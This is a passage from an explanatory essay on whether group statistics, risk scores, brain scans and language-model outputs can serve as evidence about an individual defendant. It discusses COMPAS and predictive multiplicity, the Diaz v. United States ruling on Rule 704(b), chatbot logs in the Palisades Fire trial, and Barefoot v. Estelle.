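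Dawid suggests making these group tests more demanding by also checking subsets of the predictions. Suppose it rains every other day in a town, and a forecaster always announces a 50 percent chance of rain. The forecasts match the weather overall, but a tester who looks only at odd-numbered days, when it always rains, will find them badly wrong. The strictest version lets the tester pick any set of days using the information the forecaster had, such as Tuesdays that follow two days of rain.

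If two forecasters use the same information and both pass every such test, their forecasts must converge in the long run. This gives their probabilities some claim to objectivity. But a forecaster could change any finite number of forecasts and still pass, so the result never determines the right probability for one day, or for Daniel. Also, no general method is guaranteed to produce forecasts that pass.

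Dawid advises treating a risk assessment as a considered bet by whoever makes it, and trusting the bet to the extent that the person's or tool's past forecasts have passed such tests. He argues against judging it by how close it comes to an individual's objective risk, because "there are no such things". A legislature could also list the facts that a tool may use, which would settle whether Daniel's brother counts, a question the statistics could not answer. The forecasts would lose some detail, but people could test them, and a prisoner could appeal on the ground that the list left out something important about him.

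### The dispute over margins of error

In 2007, Hart, Michie and Cooke argued in the *British Journal of Psychiatry* that risk tools are of little use in single cases because the margin of error for one person is very large. Imrey and Dawid set out the argument in detail to refute it.

Hart and colleagues used the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, which sorts violent offenders into nine categories, as one of their main examples. In the fifth category, 35 percent of 116 offenders committed another violent act. Hart and colleagues gave a 95 percent confidence interval of 27 to 44 percent for the group and 3 to 91 percent for an individual member. They concluded that the margins of error for individuals were "so high as to render the test results virtually meaningless".

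They obtained the wider range by entering a sample size of 1 instead of 116 into a standard formula for the uncertainty around a proportion. They defended this with a card game, which Dawid quotes. A player wins unless the dealer turns over a diamond. Over 10,000 deals, the formula gives a range of 74 to 76 percent for the player's rate of winning. The range is 66 to 82 percent over 100 deals and 12 to 99 percent for a single deal.

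But a single deal is either won or lost, so its success rate can only be 0 or 100 percent. Anyone who knows the deck still knows that the chance of winning is exactly 75 percent. Entering a sample size of 1 into the formula while keeping the 35 percent implies that 35 percent of one man reoffended, which is impossible. Imrey and Dawid add that the formula estimates the rate in a group, whatever the sample size. Hart and colleagues would have needed repeated outcomes from individuals, or assumptions about how risk varies within a category, to calculate an interval for one person's own risk. They had neither, so the interval they reported is meaningless, not just very wide.

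Hart and colleagues also argued that the groups' intervals overlapped so much that only three of the nine categories were distinct. Imrey and Dawid recalculated the intervals using the steady rise in reoffending from one category to the next and found five distinct categories. More data would narrow the intervals further.

The rebuttal answers a bad argument against risk tools, but it gives their users little reassurance about individuals. No interval from such data, however narrow, shows how much risk varies among people with the same score. Dawid gives the example of a program that experts use in civil commitment cases, which estimates the likelihood that a named person will be violent in the next several months as "between 20 and 32 percent". If the program's developers recorded one outcome per person, this can only be a range for people whom the program classifies the same way, though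 a reader would naturally take it as a range for the named person's risk.

Imrey and Dawid call a group rate of this kind an "individualized" risk, because it describes people who share characteristics with the person. They reserve "individual" for a risk that belongs to one person alone. Lawyers use "individualized" for evidence that goes beyond group frequencies, so when an expert tells a court that a score is individualized, the judge may understand nearly the opposite of what the expert means.

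Group rates can still be useful. Imrey and Dawid ask what people would do if there were a 50 percent chance of an attempted murder in the next week. Nobody could predict whether the attempt would happen, but most people would at least consider taking precautions.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

The choice of model can matter as much as the choice of group. Predictive multiplicity occurs when several models are equally accurate overall but disagree about particular people. Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, measured it on rearrest data, including records of 5,380 people whom COMPAS had assessed. They used simple models that add up weighted facts about a person and predict rearrest if the total is high enough.

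The best such model was wrong about 32.7 percent of the people whose records it was trained on, and slightly more often about new people. Marx and colleagues then searched for other models with an error rate at most one percentage point higher. One of these contradicted the best model's prediction for 17 percent of people, and 44 percent of people received the opposite prediction from at least one of them. For one person, the best model predicted rearrest, while another model with the same error rate predicted no rearrest.

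Across eight sets of data on rearrest or missed court dates, the share of people whose prediction could change in this way ranged from 4 to 53 percent. In data on violent rearrest, it was 72.9 percent for African Americans and 37.2 percent for white people. Choosing the rival model with the smallest racial gap in accuracy did not single out one model, because 102 models also came within one percentage point of the smallest gap.

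Better prediction would reduce how much equally accurate models can disagree. If two models are each wrong about a third of people and their errors don't overlap, they disagree about two-thirds of people. If the best model is wrong about only 1 percent, an equally accurate rival can disagree with it about at most 2 percent.

These figures are close to a worst case, because Marx and colleagues searched for the rival models that disagreed most. When they compared only models that a common software package produced under different settings, the largest disagreement with the best model was 7 percent instead of 17, and 10 percent of people received conflicting predictions instead of 44. Models from two real developers might disagree less often than the larger figures suggest, but a defendant cannot know unless someone builds the rival model.

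Models that make the same yes-or-no predictions can also assign different probabilities to the same case. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) gives an example with 400 made-up cases. Two models make the same yes-or-no prediction for every case, but one gives a particular case a risk of 9.3 percent and the other gives it 40 percent. That difference could decide the outcome if the judge sees a probability or a risk band.

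### How to make two models agree

Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, show that such disagreements need not last if both sides accept the same data. The method works as follows:

1. Find the people for whom one model gives a noticeably higher probability than the other, and separately the people for whom it gives a noticeably lower one.
2. If either group is large, compare each model's average forecast for that group with what actually happened. The averages differ, so at least one model must be wrong about the group.
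3. Shift the wrong model's forecasts for that group until their average matches the actual rate.
4. Repeat until the models agree about nearly everyone.

Suppose one model uses only age and criminal record and gives each of 1,000 men a 60 percent chance of rearrest. A second model also uses work and treatment, and gives a 30 percent chance to the 200 men who had both. Police rearrested 60 of those 200, so the first model's forecasts for them were 30 percentage points above their actual rearrest rate. A forecast's squared error is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 for an arrest and 0 for none. Lowering the first model's forecasts for these men to 30 percent reduces their average squared error from 0.30 to 0.21. Every such correction reduces a model's error, which cannot fall below zero, so the corrections must eventually end.

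The amount of data this requires does not grow with the number of facts recorded about each person. According to Roth and colleagues, the guarantee would be the same even if the record included the position of every molecule in a person's body.

The result only seems to contradict Marx and colleagues, who compared models of one fixed type. Roth and colleagues allow the corrected model to take a new form, so a points table that a clerk can fill in by hand might not stay that simple after a few corrections.

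The method guarantees that the models will agree, but not that they will be correct. Roth and colleagues compare a world in which every day has a 50 percent chance of rain with one in which God chose the rainy days at random before time began. No weather record could distinguish the two. Similarly, two models that learn from the same arrest records will come to agree about arrests, even if the records reflect where police patrol more than who commits crimes.

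The guarantee also leaves out a small share of people. Roth and colleagues imagine a man called Kasey, one of the 1 percent about whom two models still disagree after the process. He has little reason to care that they agree about everyone else. Daniel could easily be in the same position. One model might learn from the data on work and treatment and another from the data on brothers, and only six men have both features that could help settle the difference.

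When models disagree about a person, Roth and colleagues propose sending the case to a panel of experts or giving the person the most favourable forecast. Either is practical when the models disagree about 1 person in 100. If 44 in 100 could get a different prediction, giving them the benefit of the doubt would change a large share of outcomes, and a court would have to ask whether the tool was worth using.

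### From the group to the witness box

Group-to-individual inference means drawing a conclusion about one member of a group from a finding about the group. In *Group to Individual (G2i) Inference in Scientific Expert Testimony*, Faigman, Monahan and Slobogin (2014) argue that it is a problem for nearly all expert evidence, because courts must decide individual cases using scientific research on groups.

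They distinguish between framework evidence, which describes a general finding, and diagnostic evidence, which applies the finding to the case. In their example, a woman of 38 with breast cancer sues a doctor who did not recommend a mammogram. The doctor's expert testifies that, according to research, the best age for the test is between 40 and 50. The patient's expert, who has seen hundreds of women, some with similar histories, testifies that this patient should have had the test at 35. The doctor's expert gives framework evidence, and the patient's expert gives diagnostic evidence.

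According to Faigman and colleagues, courts sometimes let experts draw conclusions about an individual from group findings and sometimes leave that to the jury, and they rarely explain why. Faigman and colleagues want judges to apply different admissibility tests to testimony about groups and testimony about individuals, because an expert can have sound general findings but no reliable way to tell whether they apply to a particular case.

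Risk scores make it easy to confuse framework evidence, which describes a group, with diagnostic evidence, which concerns one person. "Police rearrested 60 percent of men with this score" is framework evidence, but "Daniel has a 60 percent chance of rearrest" sounds diagnostic. When the score appears on a printout under Daniel's name, readers can move from the first statement to the second without any expert having to defend that step. A study of past prisoners can support the statement about the group, but it supports the statement about Daniel only if the board knows nothing else that sets him apart from the men in the study. In *Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's highest court required that judges who see COMPAS scores at sentencing receive a warning that the scores come from group data.

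### Do more facts change the kind of evidence?

The theories that distinguish a witness's testimony from a bus company's market share mostly treat risk scores like the market share. Enoch and colleagues ask whether the evidence would have been different if the claim were false. If Daniel were going to stay out of trouble, his age, convictions and brother's record would be the same, and so would any score based only on those facts. Smith asks whether an error would need a special explanation. If a man with a score of 90 percent stays out of trouble, he is one of the 10 percent who do, so the error needs no special explanation.

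The source of the facts matters more here than their number. In Ross's version of the blue bus case, the tyre marks and the hubcap help because the bus that hit the pedestrian left them. An offence that has not happened yet cannot have left any traces, so a forecast cannot draw on such evidence, however much data it uses. The best substitute is a sign of something that could cause the offence. Jorgensen mentions the purchase of large quantities of ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser that can be used in bombs. A plan to build a bomb would explain the purchase and might later cause an explosion, so on Thomson's causal account the purchase is evidence about this buyer in particular. Daniel's treatment may be a weaker example, if he finished it because he wanted to change.

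Extra facts can also make a prediction more resilient. Jorgensen argues that before harming someone, a decision-maker needs a belief that is resilient as well as confident, meaning that new information is unlikely to push the confidence below the required level. The more serious the harm, the more resilient the belief must be. Daniel's 60 percent fell to 30 when the board learned about his work and treatment, so it was not resilient. New information is less likely to change a score that already takes thousands of facts into account, though a rival model might still give a different answer from the same facts. Jorgensen thinks that statistical evidence cannot be resilient enough without other evidence to support it.

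Jorgensen also doesn't think that a more personal score treats someone as an individual. A tool can use thousands of inputs to tailor its answer to one person and still base that answer on how other people behaved. Jorgensen also requires that people be able to anticipate and avoid the facts that count against them. Machine learning makes this requirement harder to meet because it may link arrest to something that seemed harmless when the person did it. Sabera builds on this argument in *Beyond “Fairness”* and concludes that basing punishment on predictions would violate the right to be treated as an individual even if the predictions were fair and accurate.

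Chiao (2023), in *Algorithmic Decision-making, Statistical Evidence and the Rule of Law*, is more sceptical of the unease. In one of his comparisons, a judge detains someone before trial because of a tool that weighs age, sex and the alleged crime. Another uses no tool and relies on the person's age, sex, demeanour, record, drug problems and lack of steady work. The second judge is also generalizing from other people, and nobody has tested those generalizations. However, that judge can consider facts that are on no form. If Daniel's brother died last year, a judge can take that into account, but a tool that only records whether a relative has been in prison cannot.

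Chiao also points out that some legal questions are about probability. A trial court asks whether the defendant did something, and a probability expresses its uncertainty about the answer. A bail court asks whether the defendant poses a high risk, which can be true even if the defendant never offends. A statistic therefore seems less out of place at a bail hearing than at the Blue Bus Company's trial. But if Dawid is right, the risk depends on the information the court uses, so asking how risky Daniel is is incomplete without specifying that information.

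Insisting on individualized evidence does not always protect defendants. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), McCleskey, a death row prisoner in Georgia, offered statistics showing that people who killed white victims were far more likely to be sentenced to death than people who killed Black victims. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against him 5–4. As Chiao describes the decision, the majority did not dispute the statistics but held that they did not show that anyone had discriminated in McCleskey's own case.

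Instead of the sensitivity test, Chiao proposes judging a method by its errors over many cases. The result then depends on the population chosen, as he shows with the prison yard where 99 of 100 prisoners attack a guard. A rule of convicting everyone in the yard does nothing to protect the one innocent man. If the test population also includes 9,900 innocent townspeople, the same rule wrongly convicts only one innocent person in 9,901, which looks excellent. Chiao accepts that a rule deserves no credit for clearing people who were never under suspicion. Developers can make a risk tool look more accurate in the same way, by testing it on a group that includes many obviously low-risk people.

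Chiao extends the discussion to language models such as ChatGPT, which learn patterns from huge amounts of text. When asked who first walked on the moon, such a model answers "Neil Armstrong" because those words are the most likely to follow, based on its training data. Chiao concludes that the answer lacks the right causal connection to the event. This seems too strict for a famous fact, because Armstrong's walk caused people to write about it, and their writing caused the model's answer. An event causes a witness's report in much the same way, though the model's causal chain is longer.

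The objection is stronger for a defendant nobody has written about. If a lawyer describes the defendant to a language model and asks whether he will reoffend, the answer depends on the description and what the model learned from text about other people, just as a risk score depends on a file and other people's records. Some systems can also search for documents. If such a system finds a receipt showing that the defendant bought a large amount of ammonium nitrate last week, the receipt is evidence about him, and the court can examine it without relying on the model's prediction.

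## Can group statistics or a machine's reading prove what a defendant intended?

In August 2020, Delilah Diaz drove from Mexico to the US border, where an officer asked her to open a rear window. She said it was manual, so he tried to open it himself, felt resistance and heard a crunch inside the door. Officers brought in a dog and an X-ray machine and found 56 packages of methamphetamine behind the door panels and under the carpet in the boot. The drugs weighed just over 54 pounds and had an estimated retail value of $368,550.

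Prosecutors had to prove that Diaz knew about the drugs, which was the only disputed issue at her trial. She told officers that she had no idea the drugs were there and that the car belonged to her boyfriend, whom she had seen two or three times and whose phone number and address she didn't know. She also had two phones, and said that one was locked and came from a friend she would rather not name. Her lawyers argued that she was a "blind mule", a courier who does not know what she is carrying.

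In *Diaz v. United States* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court decided whether a federal rule should have kept the jury from hearing a sentence of testimony by Andrew Flood, a Homeland Security agent. The prosecution called Flood, who had not worked on the case, and he testified that "in most circumstances, the driver knows they are hired" to move drugs.

### An exception for mental states

Many American courts once barred witnesses from giving opinions on an "ultimate issue", a question that the jury must answer. Federal courts abandoned the ban in 1975. In 1982 a jury acquitted John Hinckley, who had shot President Reagan, by reason of insanity after experts for each side disagreed about whether he was sane. Congress responded by restoring part of the ban as Federal Rule of Evidence 704(b).

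Rule 704(b) applies only to criminal cases. It bars expert witnesses from giving an opinion on whether the defendant had a mental state that is an element of the crime or of a defence, and leaves that question to "the trier of fact alone."

The trial judge ruled that Flood could testify that most couriers know what they are carrying, but not that all do. Flood explained that an unknowing driver might take the drugs anywhere, and that the traffickers would then have to get them back unnoticed. On cross-examination he agreed that traffickers sometimes use unknowing couriers. The jury convicted Diaz, and the judge sentenced her to seven years in prison. Before sentencing, she admitted that she had made up the boyfriend, had smuggled drugs before and had volunteered for this trip.

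### "Most" and "all"

The Supreme Court upheld the conviction six to three. Justice Thomas, writing for the majority, imagined an expert at an arson trial who says that all people in the defendant's position set fires maliciously. That expert has given an opinion about the defendant, even without naming him, because "all" includes him. If the expert says "most" instead, the defendant could be an exception, and the jury still has to decide whether he is.

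The fact that most couriers know about the drugs doesn't logically prove that a particular courier knew, but jurors don't need logical certainty to convict. A juror who knows only that fact would naturally conclude that this courier probably knew.

Justice Gorsuch made a similar point in dissent. He noted that nobody thought Flood could have testified that Diaz "most likely knew", and he could not see why the rule would allow Flood to state the same probability for a group that included her. He also argued that if testimony about most couriers is not about Diaz's mental state, it is hard to see how it is relevant to her trial. This second argument is weaker, because testimony about the weight of the drugs is also relevant to what Diaz knew, yet it gives no opinion about her mental state.

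Gorsuch's account of the agents' record is more troubling for the majority. Government agents used to testify, often successfully, that all couriers know what they are carrying, and nobody can say how many people are in prison because juries believed them. The government backed away from the claim after too much evidence emerged of couriers who didn't.

Affron, in *Modus Operandi and Mindreading in Diaz v. United States* (2025), objects for a different reason. Diaz did not dispute that she had carried the drugs, so saying that most drivers know was the same as saying that most people caught like this are guilty. A prosecutor normally can't use a defendant's own earlier crimes to argue that she probably committed another. Affron thinks the rule for using strangers' crimes should be at least as strict, since a defendant can't test whether she resembles those strangers.

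Affron would have allowed the testimony that prosecutors originally promised, that traffickers generally do not entrust large quantities of drugs to people who don't know about them. A juror would draw nearly the same conclusion from it as from testimony that most drivers know. But it concerns organisations Flood had studied, and a lawyer can ask him how he learned about their practices. On Thomson's causal account, it is also better evidence, because a gang's refusal to trust an unwitting driver would explain why this driver knew.

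### Who gains from group testimony?

Justice Jackson joined the majority and wrote separately that the rule treats both sides alike. Diaz had called a car specialist, who testified that a driver of that car would almost certainly not know about the drugs. In Jackson's view, the defence could also have called an expert on how common blind mules are. She gave two other examples of experts who would help jurors who might otherwise assume guilt too easily: a psychiatrist who explains how people with severe schizophrenia usually understand their own violence, and an expert on how abused women respond to a threat. *Addressing Mental States in Expert Witness Testimony* (2025), a summary in a forensic psychiatry journal, welcomes the ruling because it preserves this role for psychiatrists.

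Jackson drew on a brief from John Monahan and other evidence professors. According to UC Law SF's *Arguments by Profs. Emily Murphy, Matt Coles Cited in SCOTUS Case*, more than 20 professors signed it, including David Faigman, Monahan's co-author on group-to-individual inference. They called testimony like Flood's "framework" evidence and argued that the jury still has to decide whether what is true of the group is true of the defendant. Jackson adopted their suggestion that judges instruct jurors on making that inference.

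Teneille Brown and Emily Murphy, who submitted the brief, criticise both the majority and Gorsuch's dissent in *In Opinion on 704(b), the Majority and Dissent Reveal Ignorance* (2024). They doubt that jurors would accept an expert's claim about "all" members of a group without testing it against other evidence, or that changing "all" to "most" makes much difference. They also think Gorsuch's scorn for "telepathy" goes too far, because jurors infer mental states from context in every trial.

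Mock jurors in the bus experiments were reluctant to rely on traffic figures but more readily accepted the same probability from an attendant. Flood testified to a group frequency as a government witness with almost 30 years of experience, so jurors may have treated his testimony like the attendant's report.

*Diaz* concerned only what a jury may hear under one rule. The prosecution also had evidence of the drugs' value and the weaknesses in Diaz's account, and the Court did not consider whether a group statistic alone would be enough for a conviction. It left trial judges free to exclude such testimony under other rules, for example because the expert's method is unreliable or because the risk of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs the testimony's value as evidence.

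### A machine that reports 97 percent

Suppose a company trains a model on records of drivers caught with drugs, and it estimates that 97 percent of couriers like Diaz knew they were carrying them. On the majority's reasoning, Rule 704(b) would not stop an expert from telling the jury that figure, because 97 percent is most couriers, not all. Gorsuch anticipated this by imagining an expert who says, "In my experience, 99% of drug couriers know." He predicted that the Court would eventually have to draw an arbitrary line or let any figure in.

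The same expert could not testify to a 97 percent chance that Diaz knew. Whether the rule applies therefore depends on the wording, even though the number and the data behind it are identical. Paul Rothstein, an evidence professor who supported the government in the case, concedes in *Expert Testimony Ruling Expands Evidence Options for Both Sides* that well-advised experts can easily word their testimony to avoid the rule. He writes that the decision has reduced it "almost to a nullity".

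Courts usually seem to prefer individualized evidence to group frequencies, which are suspect in the blue bus case. Rule 704(b) reverses this preference by allowing an expert to give the group frequency but not a conclusion about the defendant's intent, even if the expert has studied every message on the defendant's phone.

A developer can also narrow the group from "couriers" to "couriers with two phones, a borrowed car and more than 50 pounds of drugs". Affron would find the narrower group easier to accept, because a defendant can argue about whether she shares its features. But if the description is so detailed that it fits only Diaz, a statement about the group is a statement about her. The government conceded that an expert may not describe a hypothetical woman who matches the defendant and say that this woman would have known about the drugs. A model that takes 100 facts about Diaz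 and returns a figure for "a driver with these facts" comes close to doing that. The Court gave no test for how large a group has to be.

The 97 percent figure most likely comes from the outcomes of past cases. Gorsuch pointed out that this makes such testimony circular, because each conviction it helps obtain becomes evidence for the next expert.

In an invented example, 1,000 drivers go on trial, and 800 of them knew about the drugs. After an agent testifies that most drivers know, jurors convict 950, including 150 who did not know. A model trained on the verdicts would estimate that 95 percent of drivers knew, though only 80 percent did. It would look well calibrated if the developer tested it on later verdicts from juries that heard similar testimony.

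Even if the 97 percent figure were accurate, it would raise the proof paradox, because juries that treated it as enough proof would convict every courier, including the 30 in every 1,000 who did not know what they were carrying.

### Brain scans

Machine evidence could also come from the defendant's own brain. For *Predicting the knowledge–recklessness distinction in the human brain* (2017), Iris Vilares and colleagues scanned 40 people as they decided whether to carry a suitcase through a checkpoint in a game. Sometimes the participants knew that the suitcase held contraband, and sometimes they knew only that it might. A machine-learning program used the scans to predict which situation a participant was in, with what the researchers called high accuracy. Its success depended on the size of the risks and on what the participants had learned about them.

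The game closely resembles Diaz's trip, and the legal difference between knowing and taking a risk could have decided her case. But the researchers knew the right answer because they had set up the game, and they scanned people during the choice itself. Nobody scanned Diaz at the border, and a scan at her trial months later could show only her brain during the trial.

Later studies have used more people without removing this obstacle. *Investigating the Neural Bases of Risky Decision Making Using Multi-Voxel Pattern Analysis* reports that a program distinguished choices of a guaranteed reward from risky choices with 70.3 percent accuracy in 133 participants. Even if that accuracy carried over to knowledge and recklessness in criminal cases, the program would be wrong about three times in ten. *Brain neuromarkers predict self- and other-related mentalizing*, which also classified mental states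 during the scan, used data from 390 people and reports 82 percent accuracy in recognising when they were thinking about themselves and 77 percent when they were thinking about someone else.

Some researchers instead look for traces of memory, which could in principle survive until a trial. *Evidence of memory from brain data* stresses that the results depend on many human choices. In one project it describes, researchers tried several algorithms and kept the one that was slightly more accurate. A developer must also choose the training data and assume that the person being tested resembles the people in it. Even if a test showed that a driver recognised a car door, it would not show what the driver knew about its contents.

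### Reading a psychiatrist's file

Language models are a cheaper approach because they can read whatever documents a case has produced. *Large language model approach to uncover reasoning patterns in forensic psychiatric assessment* tested whether a model, given one section of a psychiatric report at a time, could separate people who were criminally responsible from people who were not. Criminal responsibility concerns whether a mental disorder excuses someone, which is a different question from what they knew or intended.

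| Section of the report | AUC |
|---|---|
| Conclusions | 0.99 |
| Psychiatric assessment | 0.90 |
| Psychological assessment | 0.88 |
| Previous records | 0.83 |
| Inpatient observations | 0.79 |
| Personal history | 0.75 |
| Legal documents | 0.56 |
| Criminal records | 0.56 |
| Physical examination | 0.41 |

The 0.99 for the reports' conclusions is the least impressive result, because that is where an examiner would be expected to give an opinion on responsibility. The model did well on sections in which a professional had already interpreted the person. It was not reliably better than chance with legal documents and criminal records, which police and prosecutors would be most likely to have. The study is therefore stronger evidence that a model can recover an expert's opinion than that it can replace the expert.

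### What people type to a chatbot

People now tell chatbots things they might once have kept to themselves or written in a diary. Prosecutors have begun to use these conversations, which concern the defendant directly.

On 20 November 2026, a federal jury in Los Angeles convicted Jonathan Rinderknecht of lighting a fire on New Year's Day 2025. The fire smouldered in root systems and flared up six days later as the Palisades Fire, which killed 12 people. His first trial had ended in June with ten of the twelve jurors in favour of acquittal, according to *Federal jury convicts man of starting the deadly 2025 Palisades Fire* (Ding, 2026).

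The ChatGPT evidence at the first trial mostly concerned Rinderknecht's outlook. The lead investigator testified that he had asked ChatGPT thousands of questions and "treated it like a diary" (*ATF Agent Reveals Palisades Arson Suspect's Fire-Focused Internet Use in Testimony*, 2026). Jurors saw queries asking for an image of corporations destroying the planet, and the agent said that many others asked for images of burning forests. The defence lawyer, Steve Haney, replied that his client had never asked for an image of a fire he had lit himself, expressed a wish to set one, or searched the internet about arson. A behavioural analyst also testified that the defendant's behaviour matched that of someone driven by "societal revenge" (Sabes, 2026, *Palisades Fire suspect allegedly driven by 'societal revenge,' behavioral analyst testifies*).

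The judge, Anne Hwang, restricted evidence of this sort. In April she had refused to suppress everything that police found with search warrants, including ChatGPT images of a city on fire that were on the defendant's phone (Clough, 2026, *Palisades Fire Suspect Can't Toss Warrants, ChatGPT Images*). In May she barred prosecutors from showing the jury AI-generated images of a burning city, which Haney called prejudicial and out of context (Associated Press, 2026). She also excluded testimony that the defendant had burned a Bible and threatened to burn down his sister's house (Miami Herald, *In Palisades fire trial, judge bars evidence of alleged burned Bible*). She told prosecutors that his political views "are not part of this case" (Bloomberg Government, *Uber Rider Describes Palisades Fire Suspect's 'Incel Energy'*).

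At the retrial, prosecutors relied less on his resentment of the rich and more on evidence that he was where the fire began, such as mobile phone data and photographs of his parked car. They also showed that while calling 911, he asked ChatGPT, "Are you at fault if a fire is lit because of ..." They argued that he was creating an alibi.

A man who had just dropped a cigarette could also have asked the question. The table uses invented probabilities to show how much this matters.

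| Explanation of the fire | Probability before the question | Chance that he would type it | Probability after the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| He lit it deliberately | 40 percent | 10 percent | 73 percent |
| He dropped a cigarette | 10 percent | 10 percent | 18 percent |
| He had nothing to do with it | 50 percent | 1 percent | 9 percent |

On these figures, the question raises the probability that he caused the fire from 50 to 91 percent. But it is not evidence that he meant to, because a deliberate fire is four times as likely as an accident both before and after the question is taken into account. It would be evidence of intent only if someone faking an alibi were more likely to type it than someone worried about a cigarette. He was recording his phone's screen when he typed it, which arguably helps the prosecution, since someone who wants proof of innocence has more reason to make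 a recording.

The verdict shows little about how much weight jurors gave the logs. One juror, who favoured acquittal when deliberations began, told Ding that the strongest evidence was Rinderknecht's testimony that he was on the hill and did not notice a fire or fireworks.

Other logs are more direct. According to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026), Florida's attorney general says that Phoenix Ikner, who is accused of killing two people at Florida State University, asked ChatGPT which gun and ammunition to use and when he would meet more people on campus. If he did, the log would be sensitive evidence in Enoch and colleagues' sense, because he probably would not have asked all three questions without a plan.

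Florida prosecutors have charged Hisham Abugharbieh with two murders. According to ABC 17 News, he allegedly asked what happens to a person who is put in a black bag and thrown in a dumpster, and then "How would they find out". Those questions would be good evidence that he wanted to hide a body. Whether they show an intent to kill depends on when he typed them and when the victims died.

Hypothetical questions and fantasies may be the hardest logs to interpret. Tech Policy Press' *When Conversations With AI Become Evidence* describes Ja-Zion Robertson, an 18-year-old in Virginia, who asked Snapchat's chatbot about shooting people who came onto his property "with hostile intent". A court later sentenced him to 25 years for first-degree murder. His question could be part of a plan to kill, or it could come from a frightened person asking about the law on self-defence. Arjun Aravind, a Massachusetts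 teenager, faces a murder trial in which his ChatGPT conversations may become evidence of his state of mind. International Business Times UK's *Could ChatGPT Chats Become Court Evidence?* (2026) calls them murder "fantasies". People also write about murder because they enjoy crime novels, so a jury would need to know what else Aravind used the chatbot for.

### The log and the interpretation

A chat log records what someone typed and when. A lawyer can show the jury the surrounding messages and propose another meaning. If a model reads the log and returns "intent to kill: 88 percent", that figure also depends on other people's messages and on whatever the developer used as the right answers. The log may be individualized evidence, but the figure adds an inference from a group to the defendant.

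Choosing what the jury sees can also involve interpretation, though less visibly. Rinderknecht asked thousands of questions, and someone had to select from them. If a prosecutor had a language model search the log for signs of anger, the quotations it found might be genuine but give a false picture of the whole log. The defence would need the complete log, and probably the instructions given to the model, to show what the model had left out.

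The log also contains the chatbot's replies. According to the affidavit against Abugharbieh, when he asked about the dumpster, ChatGPT replied that it sounded dangerous. That was a machine's response to a single message, but a juror could take it as an independent judgment of what he meant. The reply helps a juror understand his next question, but it is not evidence that his purpose was dangerous.

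An expert may also pass on a model's view as his own. CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* describes an expert in a multimillion-dollar lawsuit who used ChatGPT to help write his report. In a federal criminal trial, Rule 704(b) would bar such an expert, like any other, from telling the jury that the defendant intended to kill, whether the opinion came from him, a model, or someone else.

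### Output without a witness

Rule 704(b) restricts what "an expert witness" may say and doesn't mention documents or software. If a prosecutor offered a printout that gave an 88 percent chance that the defendant intended to kill, and no expert testified about it, a court would have to decide whether the rule applied.

The rule's wording favours the prosecutor, and so does *Diaz*, in which the Court read the rule as a narrow exception that covers "only expert opinions", and only in criminal cases. The defence could rely on the rule's last sentence, which reserves the defendant's mental state for the trier of fact "alone". It could also argue that Congress, having stopped psychiatrists from telling jurors what a defendant like Hinckley was thinking, is unlikely to have meant to allow the same opinion from a source that nobody can cross-examine.

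The defence has the better argument about the rule's purpose, but *Diaz* suggests that the present Court would start with the text. A judge who thought the rule did not apply could still exclude the printout as unreliable or unfairly prejudicial. The draft Rule 707 would extend the reliability test for expert testimony to machine output offered without an expert, but it would not extend the ban on opinions about the defendant's mental state. If a model passed the reliability test, the jury could then see a conclusion that no expert could state in testimony.

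Rule 704(b) restricts expert testimony about a defendant's intent only in criminal cases. If an insurer refuses to pay for a burned house because it believes the owner started the fire, the rule does not stop the insurer's expert from telling a civil jury that a model's analysis of the owner's messages shows intent. The owner would have to challenge the model itself.

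## How have courts treated scores that predict reoffending?

In 1978 a Texas jury convicted Thomas Barefoot of murdering a police officer. The jurors then had to decide whether there was "a probability" that he would commit violent crimes and remain a threat to society. If they answered yes, and also found that the killing was deliberate, Texas law required a death sentence.

The prosecution relied heavily on two psychiatrists, John Holbrook and James Grigson. Neither had examined Barefoot or asked to. A prosecutor described Barefoot's history in a long hypothetical question and asked each for an opinion. Barefoot had two drug convictions and two for possessing firearms, but none for violence, and he had escaped from a New Mexico jail. Grigson placed him "above ten" on a ten-point scale of sociopaths and put the chance of future violence at "one hundred percent and absolute". The jury answered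 yes after an hour.

In *Barefoot v. Estelle* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a death sentence after psychiatrists had testified that the defendant would be dangerous. Barefoot argued that psychiatrists could not predict dangerousness, and the American Psychiatric Association supported him. Its best estimate was that two out of three of its members' predictions of long-term violence were wrong. The majority thought that barring such testimony would be like asking it to "disinvent the wheel", because judges and parole boards routinely predict conduct. It also reasoned that if jurors could predict dangerousness, it made little sense to stop psychiatrists from giving an opinion. The Court trusted cross-examination and opposing experts to expose bad predictions, although Barefoot's lawyers had not called an expert at his trial.

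The majority's first argument shows that the law needs predictions, but not that psychiatrists are good at making them. Justice Blackmun argued in dissent that psychiatrists had no special skill at this and that a layperson with the relevant statistics could do at least as well.

A prediction that is right one time in three can still be evidence. Suppose that one in nine comparable prisoners goes on to commit serious violence. If a psychiatrist's prediction raises the probability to one in three, the odds rise from 1:8 to 1:2, so the prediction has a likelihood ratio of 4. A juror could reasonably give that some weight. But the jurors in Barefoot heard Grigson say "one hundred percent", and no other psychiatrist told them that the real figure was closer to 33 percent.

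The jury's question was also odd, because Texas required proof beyond reasonable doubt of "a probability" of violence and the legislature had not specified how large it had to be. A juror can be sure beyond reasonable doubt that a man has a one-in-three chance of committing a violent crime. If that chance is enough, the profession's own error rate is no obstacle to a death sentence, but if "a probability" means more likely than not, the error rate is a strong reason to answer no.

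Texas executed Barefoot in 1984. Perlin (2024), in *Their Futures, So Full of Dread*, calls the ruling in his case the Supreme Court's most criticised criminal procedure decision in modern history. The Texas Defender Service's *Deadly Speculation*, a study of expert predictions in the state's capital trials, accuses prosecution experts of misleading juries with false predictions. The decision still matters for risk scores because the Court refused to treat a high error rate as a constitutional bar to predictions, even in a death penalty case.

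### Indiana welcomes the scores

Blackmun's point about statistics could have been used to argue for replacing psychiatrists with risk tools. By 2010 many American probation departments used such tools, and Indiana's highest court approved of them in *Anthony Malenchik v. State of Indiana* (2010).

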